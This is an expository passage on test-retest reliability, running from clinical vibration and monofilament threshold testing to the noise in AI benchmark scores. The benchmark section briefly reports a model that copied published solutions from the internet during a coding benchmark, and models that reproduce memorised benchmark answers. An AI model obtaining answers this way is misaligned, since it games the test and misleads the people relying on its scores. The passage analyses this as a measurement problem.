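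Some of the forced-choice errors came from lucky guesses. In one session, a volunteer's correct choices brought the vibration down to zero, and the volunteer then picked the "right" post four times in a row with neither post vibrating. The forced-choice threshold was 0 units in that session and 0.5 in the other, while the method of limits gave 1.3 and 1.2. After the first mistake, the manufacturer's rule lowered the vibration whenever two out of three choices were correct. Someone who feels nothing will meet that condition half the time by guessing, so below the threshold the level is as likely to fall further as to rise back toward the threshold. Gerr and Letz thought a forced-choice test would need 100 or more trials to be reliable enough for diagnosis.

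However, the two methods differed less in error than their correlations suggest. The SD of the differences between sessions was 0.29 units for the method of limits and 0.33 for forced choice. The volunteers' thresholds also varied more under the method of limits, which by itself raises a correlation. The method of limits still had the smaller error relative to its thresholds, because the forced-choice thresholds were only about half as high.

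In the diabetes study, the forced-choice test on toes had an excellent ICC of 0.96, but its SEM was twice that of the forced-choice test on healthy fingers, which had a poor correlation of 0.51 and an SEM of about 0.23 units. Toes have much higher thresholds than fingers, and people with diabetes differ much more from one another than healthy volunteers do. This wider spread can raise the coefficient even when the measurement error is larger. Gerr and Letz saw the same effect within their own group when they used the method of limits. The correlation was 0.97 for the dominant big toe and 0.83 for the dominant index finger, although the differences between sessions were more than three times as large on the toe. They called the toe's higher correlation an artefact of its greater variance.

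They also looked for the best way to average the runs. Averaging eight runs gave an SD of 0.29 units for the differences between sessions, and averaging only the middle two of four runs gave 0.27. If the errors in each run were independent, averaging eight runs should have given a clearly smaller SD. Averaging more runs from the same session cannot remove an error that lasts the whole session and changes before the next. Most of the error was probably of this kind, caused by something like the position of the finger or the volunteer's idea of what counts as feeling a vibration.

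Duke, McEvoy and colleagues (2007), in *Vibrotactile threshold measurement for detecting peripheral neuropathy*, used a biothesiometer on a much larger group of 901 people aged 55 to 85 without diabetes. Repeat measurements differed by small but statistically significant amounts, though in a group that large even a trivial difference can be significant. They too recommend only a few measurements, suggesting that the average of two rising ones, at least a minute apart, may be enough.

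### The tuning fork against the biothesiometer

Clinics see their patients at intervals closer to a year than to a week. Wittenberg, Svendsen and colleagues (2021), in *Test‐retest and time dependent variation and diagnostic values of vibratory sensation*, tested healthy adults with a graduated tuning fork and a biothesiometer at the start of the study and again after six and 52 weeks. The 37 people with complete results showed no significant overall drift on either instrument. The ICC was 0.60 for the fork and 0.64 for the biothesiometer.

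These results and those from the Vibratron II are easier to compare as detectable changes. The table gives the detectable change that Domínguez-Muñoz and colleagues report and, for the other tests, one calculated from the published error.

| Study | Test | Reliability coefficient | Average threshold | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domínguez-Muñoz and colleagues | Vibratron II, forced choice, toe | 0.96 | 5.5 units | 1.38 units |
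| Gerr and Letz | Vibratron II, forced choice, finger | 0.51 | 0.82 units | 0.65 units |
| Gerr and Letz | Vibratron II, method of limits, finger | 0.81 | 1.5 units | 0.57 units |
| Wittenberg and colleagues | Biothesiometer, toe | 0.64 | 10 volts | 6.6 volts |
| Wittenberg and colleagues | Graduated tuning fork, toe | 0.60 | 6.3 marks out of 8 | 1.9 marks |

Wittenberg and colleagues concluded that the biothesiometer has no advantage over the fork, partly because the biothesiometer's readings changed by larger percentages. Between the first and last tests, the middle half of the changes ran from −10% to +7% on the fork and from about −20% to +20% on the biothesiometer. But a percentage means little on the fork's scale, where a higher mark means better sensation. Losing one mark is a 12.5% change for someone who starts at 8 and a 50% change for someone who starts at 2.

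A fairer comparison is how many detectable changes fit between a healthy reading and an abnormal one. Wittenberg and colleagues put the limit of normal at 3.8 marks for the fork and 27.3 volts for the biothesiometer. Starting from the averages in the table, a healthy person's reading would have to fall by 2.5 marks or rise by 17 volts to reach those limits. That is 1.3 detectable changes on the fork and 2.6 on the biothesiometer, so the biothesiometer should give an earlier warning. This agrees with a study cited in *Vibration threshold in non-diabetic subjects*, which found the biothesiometer better for following patients over time. The calculation assumes that errors stay constant as thresholds rise. Wittenberg and colleagues saw no sign that errors grew, but they checked this only in healthy people.

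The biothesiometer's advantage did not extend to diagnosis. Wittenberg and colleagues also used both instruments on 195 patients with suspected polyneuropathy (damage to many nerves at once), of whom 98 had it. The graduated fork detected 58% of them and correctly cleared 74% of the others. The biothesiometer detected 47% and cleared 77%. An ordinary tuning fork without a scale detected 61% but cleared only 63%. The neurologists had used sensory tests among other evidence to make the diagnoses, so these figures may somewhat overstate the tests' accuracy. How well a test tracks change is a poor guide to how well it separates the ill from the healthy.

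Results for a single instrument can also vary greatly between studies. Ribič and Šarabon list one study in which the coefficient of variation, the error as a percentage of the average, was 31% to 34% for the Vibratron II and 6% to 8% for a neurothesiometer. Domínguez-Muñoz and colleagues found an error of only 9% with the Vibratron II. Different units could explain part of the gap but not all of it, because 9% in vibration units is only about 18% in microns. A clinic would do better to measure its own error than to use one from a paper.

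### A staircase on a smartphone

A test that patients could take at home would make frequent retesting much cheaper. Adenekan, Yoshida and colleagues wrote an app that runs a staircase with an iPhone's vibration motor, and tested it in *Reliability of Smartphone-Based Vibration Threshold Measurements* (2024). Ten healthy adults in their twenties rested a finger or toe on the phone and took the test three times in a row on each of two days. The ICCs were 0.92 and 0.95 at the hand, and 0.80 and 0.73 at the foot.

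The researchers also tried a version in which the vibration faded over 20 seconds, like a tuning fork's, until the participant said "stop". It was less reliable at the hand, with ICCs of 0.56 and 0.78, perhaps because the app took time to recognise the word. An ordinary tuning fork, with the experimenter counting the seconds until the participant stopped feeling it, had an ICC of 0.30 at the foot on the first day and 0.76 on the second. These figures are very rough because only ten people took part. The 95% confidence interval for the ICC of 0.30 runs from −0.06 to 0.71.

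The staircase results are promising but come from an easy test of repeatability. Three measurements within one session share the same skin temperature, mood and phone position, and the researchers calculated the ICC separately for each day. A high within-day ICC doesn't show that a reading from March would match one from April, which is what a patient at home would need.

In a second experiment, 15 adults used the app first with only printed instructions and then with an experimenter's help. Their thresholds did not differ significantly between the two tests, though many people put their finger or toe in the wrong place without help. One person felt nothing because they put the phone on the floor, which damped the vibration, instead of on the pillow provided. Everyone did the unguided test first, so practice could have hidden or created a difference.

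### Agreement between podiatrists

Many clinics record only whether a foot is normal or abnormal. Researchers usually measure the repeatability of such verdicts with Cohen's kappa, the agreement between two sets of verdicts after allowing for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two podiatrists examine the same 50 people and each finds ten with abnormal feet, but only seven people are in both groups. Each podiatrist therefore calls three of the other's ten abnormal cases normal. They still agree on 44 of the 50 people, or 88%. If each had picked ten people at random, they would have agreed on 68% on average, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.63.

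Lanting and colleagues found about this much agreement in practice. Three podiatrists, with zero to ten years' experience, examined 50 people with type 2 diabetes, and 44 of them came back after seven days. The podiatrists did not know one another's results or their own earlier ones. Kappa between the three podiatrists was 0.61 for both a neurothesiometer and a monofilament test at four places on the foot, and 0.54 for the monofilament test at ten places.

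Kappa between each podiatrist's verdicts a week apart ranged from 0.52 to 0.78 for the neurothesiometer, from 0.34 to 0.67 for the four-place test and from 0.44 to 0.77 for the ten-place test. All three podiatrists were more consistent with ten places than with four, possibly because the four-place test classes a foot as abnormal after a single miss, whereas the ten-place test allows three misses.

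Experience did not clearly improve agreement between examiners. On the neurothesiometer, the two most experienced podiatrists agreed with each other less (0.48) than the two least experienced did (0.78), though both figures have wide margins of error. In a separate group of 24 people, two podiatrists using tuning forks agreed with each other in the same session (0.63 to 0.68) better than either agreed with themselves a week later (0.41 to 0.57). The samples are small, but the results fit the pattern that Gerr and Letz found. Differences between sessions seem to matter at least as much as differences between examiners.

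Classifying a threshold as normal or abnormal also discards information. Lanting and colleagues counted an average above 25 volts on the neurothesiometer as abnormal. By that rule, a patient who scores 24 volts one week and 26 the next counts as a disagreement, while one who goes from 26 to 45 volts counts as an agreement. The same kind of instrument can therefore have an excellent ICC and a mediocre kappa, as in the studies that Ribič and Šarabon review.

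### Practice

People may also get better at the test with practice. In *Examining practice effects in repeated measurements of vibration perception thresholds*, Ekman, Persson Löfgren and Dahlin (2019) tested 20 healthy adults eight times, monthly for the first six tests and then 12 and 18 months after the start. Each test covered seven frequencies on both the index and little fingers.

Over the six monthly tests, thresholds fell significantly in eight of the 14 combinations. The four falls at 8 to 32 Hz were about 3 to 5 dB, and the four at 250 and 500 Hz were about 7 to 10 dB. The largest, 9.8 dB on the index finger at 500 Hz, means people could feel a vibration about a third as strong as the weakest they could feel at the start. Much of the improvement had gone by the tests in the 12th and 18th months. Thresholds were then significantly lower than in the first test in only four combinations,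 by at most 5.2 dB.

Ekman and colleagues concluded that clinics testing people once or twice a year can ignore practice. This seems reasonable at 125 Hz, close to the frequency of many clinical instruments, where the index finger was only 0.8 dB better after 18 months. It seems less reasonable at 250 and 500 Hz, where the same finger was still 4 to 5 dB better. A patient who improved that much through practice while losing 5 dB through nerve damage would appear stable. The study had no comparison group that took only the first and last tests, so some of the change could have come from the season or other conditions rather than practice.

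Gerr and Letz's results suggest that practice probably made their volunteers readier to say they felt a faint vibration, rather than making their fingers more sensitive. The volunteers' average threshold fell by 9% between sessions with the method of limits, where they had to decide for themselves whether they felt anything, but did not change with forced choice, where they had to pick a post. If their fingers had become more sensitive, both thresholds should have fallen. Practice doesn't always lower thresholds, since those of the 90 people with diabetes rose slightly in the second week.

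### Steps, errors and the end of the scale

Three things limit resolution: measurement error, the size of the instrument's steps, and where its scale ends.

Monofilaments are the clearest example of uneven steps between test levels. A full set has 20 fibres, from about 0.008 grams to 300 grams. The number printed on each is the logarithm of ten times its force in milligrams, and these numbers are unevenly spaced, so the step from filament 4.08 to 4.17 raises the force by 23%, while the step from 5.46 to 5.88 raises it by 163%. A decline of two filaments can therefore mean very different losses in different patients.

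Kits with fewer filaments are coarser still. *Correlations of strength, proprioception, and tactile sensation to return-to-sports readiness*, a study of people recovering from knee surgery, used six filaments of 0.07, 0.4, 2, 4, 10 and 300 grams. On this kit, people who can just feel 11 grams and people who can just feel 290 grams all score 300. A patient could therefore lose most of the feeling in a foot between visits with no change in score, while a tiny loss could move another patient from 10 to 300.

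Even with all 20 filaments, the measurement error is larger than one filament step. For *Validity and Reliability of Criteria for Plantar Sensation Assessment Using Semmes–Weinstein Monofilament* (2022), Nakamoto, Ideguchi and colleagues tested ten healthy students twice, 15 minutes apart, to find the thinnest filament each could feel three times in a row. When the same examiner repeated the test, the ICC ranged from 0.41 to 0.82, depending on the part of the foot. The researchers advise treating a change of more than three filaments as real.

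That advice is probably too generous, because it relies on the interquartile range, which covers only the middle half of the differences between the two tests. At the base of the big toe, that middle half ran from −2 to +2 filaments. If the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of them fall within nearly six filaments of zero. At the middle of the ball of the foot, where the middle half ran from −1 to +1, the same limit is about three filaments. Ten people are too few to estimate either limit precisely, but a change of four filaments could easily be error at the base of the big toe and a real loss at the ball of the foot.

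A device's maximum output limits its resolution in patients with severe neuropathy. They often cannot feel a Biothesiometer even at full power, so their thresholds are off its scale. Van Deursen, Sanchez and colleagues (2001), in *Vibration perception threshold testing in patients with diabetic neuropathy*, built a stronger device, the Maxivibrometer, and compared the two on the soles of people with neuropathy and matched healthy people. The Maxivibrometer gave a threshold for every participant, and all but one of its ICCs were above 0.94. The results showed that loss of feeling can extend far beyond the Biothesiometer's range. The Biothesiometer was also very repeatable, with an ICC of 0.93, but only in mild to moderate neuropathy.

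A ceiling can make a test look more reliable. If a clinic records everyone who feels nothing at full power as 50 volts, those patients' retests will agree perfectly even if their nerves get worse. Researchers sometimes have to invent a value for such patients. *Characteristics of Abnormalities in Somatosensory Submodalities Observed in Residents Exposed to Methylmercury* assigned a threshold of 400 grams to people who could not feel the 300-gram filament, so that the calculations could include them. This keeps the most damaged patients in the average, but the researchers chose the extra 100 grams rather than measuring it.

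Newer instruments have the same problem. Lindholm, Löndahl and colleagues (2019), in *Strong association between vibration perception thresholds at low frequencies*, tested 535 people with type 1 diabetes at six frequencies, and at every frequency some of them could not feel the strongest vibration. The device's strongest vibration was about 40 dB above the median threshold at 125 Hz but only 19 dB above it at 4 Hz. The device therefore had the least room to measure high thresholds at 4 Hz, where thresholds were among those most strongly associated with foot ulcers.

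### Following one patient or sorting many

The vibrometers and the biothesiometer can track change in one patient if the patient's thresholds stay within the device's range and the change is fairly large. With the biothesiometer, a healthy person's reading would have to rise from 10 to about 17 volts to show a real change. Ribič and Šarabon advise using the same device every time, because two devices set to the same voltage may move the skin by different amounts. Testing on several days can also reduce the error. If each yearly measurement is the average of two sessions on separate days, and their errors are independent, the smallest detectable change falls by a factor of √2. For the Vibratron II on diabetic toes, it would fall from 25% to about 18% of the average threshold.

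The graduated fork can track only large losses, because the gap between a healthy result and an abnormal one is little more than the smallest change the fork can detect. The full set of monofilaments has a similar limit, and works best at the places on the foot where its results repeat well. The smartphone staircase might prove better than either, but nobody can recommend it for tracking losses until its smallest detectable change has been measured by retesting people with neuropathy over weeks or months.

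The ordinary tuning fork and the 10-gram monofilament can only sort people into groups. Lanting and colleagues suggest using more than one such test and repeating them regularly. But when a patient passes both tests two years in a row, the doctor can't tell how much closer the patient has come to failing.

A test that is too coarse for one patient may still be good enough for a clinical trial, because individual errors partly cancel in an average. *Measuring health-related quality of life in chronic headache* shows this for a questionnaire. One person's score had to change by 15 to 28 points, depending on the scale and the direction, to exceed the measurement error, while a group's average had to change by only 3 to 8. The smallest detectable change in a group's average is the individual figure divided by the square root of the number of people, so the biothesiometer's 6.6 volts becomes about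 1.1 volts in a group of 37. A trial could therefore show that a treatment slows nerve damage on average even if no doctor could confirm it in any single patient. Averaging does not help with patients whose thresholds are beyond the instrument's range, so a trial in severe neuropathy would need an instrument like the Maxivibrometer.

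## Why scores on fixed AI benchmarks do not repeat well

Benchmark scores often repeat no better than patients' vibration thresholds, even though a patient's nerves may change a little in the week between two tests and an AI model stays the same unless its developer alters it. The scores vary because two testers rarely run a benchmark in the same way. In 2024, for example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI, an independent research organisation that runs benchmarks, tested the model on the same questions 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. It blamed the gap on different settings but couldn't trace it further, because testers often don't publish their prompt (the text they give the model).

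### Which items were drawn

The questions in a benchmark are a small sample of those its makers could have asked, and another sample would have given a different score. If a model answers a share p of n independently drawn questions correctly, the standard error of its score is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The last column of the table applies the formula for the smallest detectable change to two models with similar scores, each tested on its own sample of questions.

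| Items | Score | Standard error | 95% interval | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 3.5 points | ±6.9 points | 9.8 points |
| 200 | 95% | 1.5 points | ±3.0 points | 4.3 points |
| 2,000 | 50% | 1.1 points | ±2.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 2,000 | 95% | 0.5 points | ±1.0 points | 1.4 points |

Using ten times as many questions cuts the error only to about a third of its size. Running the same 200 questions again cannot reveal this error, because any questions that happened to be unusually easy or hard for the model are in both runs. The error can appear when testers use different questions, which happens even on a supposedly fixed benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in a coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, for two of its models because of technical problems. A model that would score 70% on all 500 tasks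 would score 73% on those 477 if it failed all 23 missing tasks.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposed that researchers report such standard errors beside their scores, which few did at the time. It also warned that the simple formula gives too small an error when questions come in groups. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions about it wrong. Accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. Some later benchmarks include error bars. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives a 95% interval for every system tested. But such an interval covers only the choice of items, and testers make many other choices.

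### Wording and format

A model may answer a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites an extreme early result in which small formatting changes moved the score of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 points.

Newer models' scores change less when the questions are altered. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks with typos and similar damage to words, stray characters around the prompt, added context, and paraphrases. They took the worst result for each kind of change. On average, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.6 points, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 5.1, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B lost more than 11. A single change also altered the ranking of six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in 63% of cases.

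These drops probably overstate the measurement error. The lowest of several results is partly low by chance, and a question full of typos is arguably a harder question. Damaged words lowered Claude's score by 6.5 points, while paraphrases lowered it by only 0.4.

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, tested eight open-weight models on about 20 rewordings of each problem. One of them, Phi-4, solved 93.4% of a set of school maths problems in their original wording, but only 38.2% in every wording. Chance alone could produce a similar drop, since a model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would solve all 20 versions of a problem only 36% of the time. The researchers also found that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain. Much of this imbalance arises because a model that starts at 93% has only 7% of the problems left to gain.

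On a short benchmark, the effects of prompt wording can be indistinguishable from random variation. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and different amounts of randomness in the model's answers. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with only 198 questions the differences were not statistically significant. Scores varied about as much when the settings stayed the same.

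### Separating ability from wording

Adding questions doesn't necessarily remove a wording effect. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, explain why with a simple model:

result on a question = true accuracy + effect of the wording + random error

True accuracy here means the model's average accuracy over all the natural ways to ask the question. Random errors cancel out over many questions, and wording effects would too if each wording were an independent draw, but a benchmark's makers tend to phrase their questions alike. If their style adds five points to a model's accuracy on every question, the results look the same as those of a model whose true accuracy is five points higher. Adding more questions in the same style would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the five-point error.

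Jo and Wilson propose rewording every question many times and averaging the results. To estimate the remaining error, they repeatedly resample whole questions, keeping each question's rewordings together, because 20 versions of one question provide less information than 20 separate questions. They tried this with seven small open-weight models on eight tasks. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task, the score on the original wording differed systematically from the average over rewordings, by up to 15 points. The original wording raised some models' scores and lowered others'. The differences were smaller for larger models, but GPT-4.1 mini's score was still off by as much as 8 points on a film recommendation task.

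They also propose a shorter test based on item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of items and the ability of subjects together. By choosing the most informative questions, the test reached a similar standard error with 4% to 27% of the benchmark. But it requires first measuring how hard each question is, using results from other models.

Both methods depend on rewordings that represent how people ask questions. Jo and Wilson had GPT-4.1 mini write the rewordings for GPQA, and a language model has its own style, so averaging over its versions may replace one bias with another. Their experiments cover only wording, although Jo and Wilson note that other settings can bias a score in the same way.

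### The scaffold and the token budget

On longer tasks, such as fixing a bug in a large program, a model works through a scaffold, software that gives it tools and manages its steps. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. On a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). The scaffold affects the score much as the procedure does in touch testing, where the same finger has a higher threshold with von Békésy tracking than with a staircase.

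Small studies can exaggerate the effect of a scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. The largest effect was on GPT-4o, which scored 0.667 with its best scaffold and 0.400 with its worst, a difference of four tasks. But when the researchers repeated one test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 without changing anything, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks.

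Dan and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with three open-weight models and three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. This is good evidence that the scaffold doesn't always matter much, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks with every scaffold, so their scores had little room to differ. The scaffold had a bigger effect on how many tokens (fragments of text) the models used. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another.

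Limits on tokens, time and memory also change scores. Epoch AI found that the larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA Diamond, but some companies that host it allow fewer, which would cut off some answers before the conclusion. Dan and colleagues gave each system 50 minutes per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 tasks but had already written a correct solution for 65 of them, so the limit lowered its score by at most 13 tasks, or 2 points. Anthropic ran another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, with six allowances of computing resources after noticing that a brief spike in memory use could end an otherwise successful attempt.

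Even scores from one company may not be comparable over time. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes how Anthropic's use of SWE-bench Verified changed. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 tasks with a planning tool, and Claude 4 on all 500 without the tool and with reasoning turned off. For Claude Opus 4.6 it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 trials, and for the next models it averaged five. Some of the apparent progress between releases may therefore come from changes in the testing, just as a patient's readings may shift when a clinic changes its vibrometer.

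### The grader

A score also depends on who or what marks the answers. For simple questions, a short program usually searches the model's text for its final choice, and it can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) analysed 140,000 answers from four models and found that much of the difference in accuracy between prompt formats depended on whether the program could read the answer. Some of a model's apparent sensitivity to format may therefore be a weakness of the grading program.

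Other benchmarks use a second AI model as the grader. Thakur and colleagues used AI models to write the rewordings, check them and mark the answers. Rewording turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 45.9% of problems with their main set of these helper models, and on 34.0% with another set. Changing the helpers barely changed the order of the tested models from most to least fragile. The researchers did not compare their graders' marks with human marks, so we can't tell which figure is more accurate.

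Grading can go wrong even on coding benchmarks, which run hidden tests on the model's program. The original grader for SWE-Bench Pro couldn't install its tests if the model had edited a certain kind of file. According to Dan and colleagues, a total of 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 failed for this reason, and none did after they repaired the grader. In one of their examples, the same answer failed under the original grader and passed under the repaired one.

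### Faulty items

Some items reject good answers however well the grader works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as tests that required a particular function name missing from the instructions. These roughly 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every task except these would score about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and this slowdown may have come from the benchmark rather than the models.

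OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks were broken too. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, at least 10 points of that 80.3% came from broken ones. Faults can raise a score as well as lower it, because some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes.

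Reviewers also disagree about how many items are faulty. OpenAI's automated review flagged 200 tasks as broken, and its human engineers flagged 249. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, though for 223 of the repairs they changed only the grading files. In one task, the instructions led models to report an app's name as "Sample.app", but the hidden test accepted only "Sample". Once the instructions mentioned the difference, five systems solved the task, which none had solved before.

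Repeated runs won't expose an item that rejects a good answer, because it rejects that answer every time. A benchmark with such items can therefore look very reliable, but the scores of unchanged models jump when someone repairs it.

### Leaked answers

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or their answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about SWE-bench Verified. For at least some tasks, each model could reproduce the official solution or the exact text of the task. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, it mentioned in its written reasoning a parameter from a later version of the software. The hidden tests required that parameter, but the instructions didn't explicitly ask for it.

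Those 31 tasks are worth about 6 points on a 500-task benchmark. The score alone doesn't show how much of a model's performance comes from memory rather than skill. The total effect of contamination could be larger than 6 points, because the model may also remember answers to tasks it could have solved anyway, or smaller, because it may have guessed some of the 31.

Models with internet access can also find answers during the test. Dan and colleagues report that one model copied published solutions on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. When they blocked the website, the model still solved 237 of these, a loss of 114 tasks or about 16 points. They also cite a separate repair of the benchmark, in which blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 failures into passes. The 15 new passes give a rough idea of how many passes would have turned into failures anyway.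 Blocking the internet doesn't remove answers that a model memorised in training, so a clean test still needs new questions.

### Saturation

All these errors are in percentage points, but a point represents more ability near the ends of a benchmark's working range than in the middle, because the curve of score against capability flattens out there. To convert an error in the score into an error in capability, divide by the slope:

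error in capability = noise in the score ÷ slope of the curve

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes this calculation possible by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. It gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and estimates each model's capability from its scores on several benchmarks. Epoch AI first adjusts the scores so that random guessing counts as 0% and the highest score possible on a faulty benchmark counts as 100%. For example, the first version of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, had errors in 40% of its items, so a raw score of 30% becomes 50%. Epoch AI also uses each model's highest score across settings, to capture the most it can do. This favours models that more people have tested, since the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

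A simple version of the ECI curve gives a capability estimate of 161.6, plus or minus 0.75, for a model that scores 50% on that hardest tier, and 176, plus or minus 4, for one that scores 95%. The noise in the score is nearly 4 points in both cases, but the second estimate is less precise because one unit of capability raises the score by about 5 points near 50% and only about 1 point near 95%.

These numbers are only rough. The calculation assumes the same noise all along the curve, but real scores usually scatter less near the ends, so the error of 4 units is probably too large. If all the noise came from the choice of items, it would shrink at a score of 95% as in the table of standard errors, and the error would be about 1.7 units, still more than twice the error in the middle. The smaller standard error of a high score is therefore misleading, because near the top the score's sensitivity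 falls faster than its noise.

SWE-Bench Pro V2 shows how saturation hides differences between models. On the full set of 642 tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 94.9%. On the 51 hardest tasks, Astra solved 46 and Gemini 30. The other 591 tasks were too easy to separate the two models, so including them made the gap in the overall score smaller. A benchmark's makers can put all their items near one difficulty, which gives fine resolution over a narrow range, or spread them out, which covers more models but leaves few items near any one model's limit.

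### Why a reliable leaderboard may not separate the leaders

Saturation also makes it easy to misread a leaderboard's reliability. As in touch testing, the ICC depends on how much the subjects differ. If a leaderboard includes both weak and strong models, and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and a measurement error of 3, its ICC is 0.96. It will almost always rank a strong model above a weak one, but the smallest detectable difference is 8.3 points. If the true scores of the leading models have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the ICC among them is about 0.3, and their order could easily change in the next test.

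Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculated a statistic closely related to the ICC for nine benchmarks of longer tasks. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking particular combinations of model and scaffold. It was only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves, with differences between scaffolds counted as error. When they pooled the benchmarks, the order of many neighbouring models was close to chance.

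Adding similar tasks, even infinitely many, would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10, because each benchmark had tested its models with only two or three scaffolds. Gerr and Letz met the same problem with vibration thresholds, where extra runs in one session did not remove an error that lasted the whole session. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Their estimates are rough because so few scaffolds were tested. For one benchmark, the estimated agreement between rankings from different scaffolds was 0.15, but the data are consistent with anything from almost zero to 0.58.

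### Comparing models on the same items

Fixed benchmarks have one big advantage, which is that every model faces the same items. If a benchmark happens to contain unusually hard questions, they lower every model's score, and much of this bad luck cancels when a researcher compares two models question by question. Miller gives the formula for such a paired comparison:

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

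The covariance is large when both models tend to fail the same questions. In Miller's invented example, two models take a 5,000-question mathematics test and each score has a standard error of 0.7 points. If the scores are treated as separate samples, the difference between them has a standard error of 1.0 points. If the models' results on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, pairing the results by question reduces that standard error to 0.7 points. Without pairing, the same reduction would take twice as many questions.

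Comparing systems on the same tasks can determine whether a small difference is detectable. In the scaffold comparison by Dan and colleagues, Kimi K3 solved 97.7% of the tasks with one scaffold and 96.0% with another. With separate samples of 642 tasks, the difference would have a margin of error of about 1.9 points, which is larger than the 1.7-point gap. The researchers used the same tasks for both scaffolds, so they could show that the gap was statistically significant.

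Pairing helps less when the failures don't overlap. With two scaffolds, GLM-5.3 failed 28 and 22 tasks, but only seven of these were the same, so pairing reduced the margin of error from about 2.1 points to only 1.8. Pairing also can't reliably separate models that both score near 100%. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.4% and 99.1% on these tasks, a difference of four failures against six. Pairing removes only errors that affect both models alike. If the prompt suits one model better, or only one has been exposed to the answers, that advantage remains in the difference between their scores.

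## Fitting a success curve and reading off a threshold

A fixed set of items can also give a threshold if the tester knows how hard each item is. The tester plots success against difficulty, fits a curve and finds the difficulty at which it crosses an agreed success rate, rather than averaging all the results into a percentage. Psychophysicists call the human version the method of constant stimuli. The examiner chooses a few vibration strengths in advance, presents each one many times in random order, and fits a success curve to the answers. The time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI progress, works in much the same way.

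### The general curve

Researchers usually write the success curve as:

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x)

Here ψ(x) is the chance of success at stimulus strength x, and F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The position of F is where the middle of the rise lies, and its slope is how steep the rise is. The guess rate γ is the chance of success without the ability, and the lapse rate λ is the chance of failure on a trial that should be easy. Because of these two rates, ψ rises from γ to 1 − λ.

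On the Vibratron II, for example, a person who feels nothing still picks the vibrating post half the time, so γ is 0.5. If someone who can feel the vibration gets 2% of the easiest trials wrong, λ is 0.02. The success rate halfway up the curve, where F is 0.5, is then 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.5, or 74%. A clinic that quotes a "50% threshold" from this test must mean the point where F is 0.5, because guessing alone keeps the success rate at 50% or above.

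Yes-or-no tests also have a guess rate, which is how often the person reports a vibration that isn't there. Dyck's algorithm estimates this rate from blank trials, but only roughly, because it uses just five.

### What a few lapses do to the fit

The usual way to fit the curve is maximum likelihood, which is sensitive to failures on easy trials. Suppose someone misses a strong vibration. If a curve gave them a 99.9% chance of feeling it, that miss multiplies the curve's likelihood by 0.001. If a shallower curve gave them a 98% chance, the miss multiplies its likelihood by 0.02. One careless answer may therefore make the shallower curve the best fit, even if it matches the answers near the threshold poorly.

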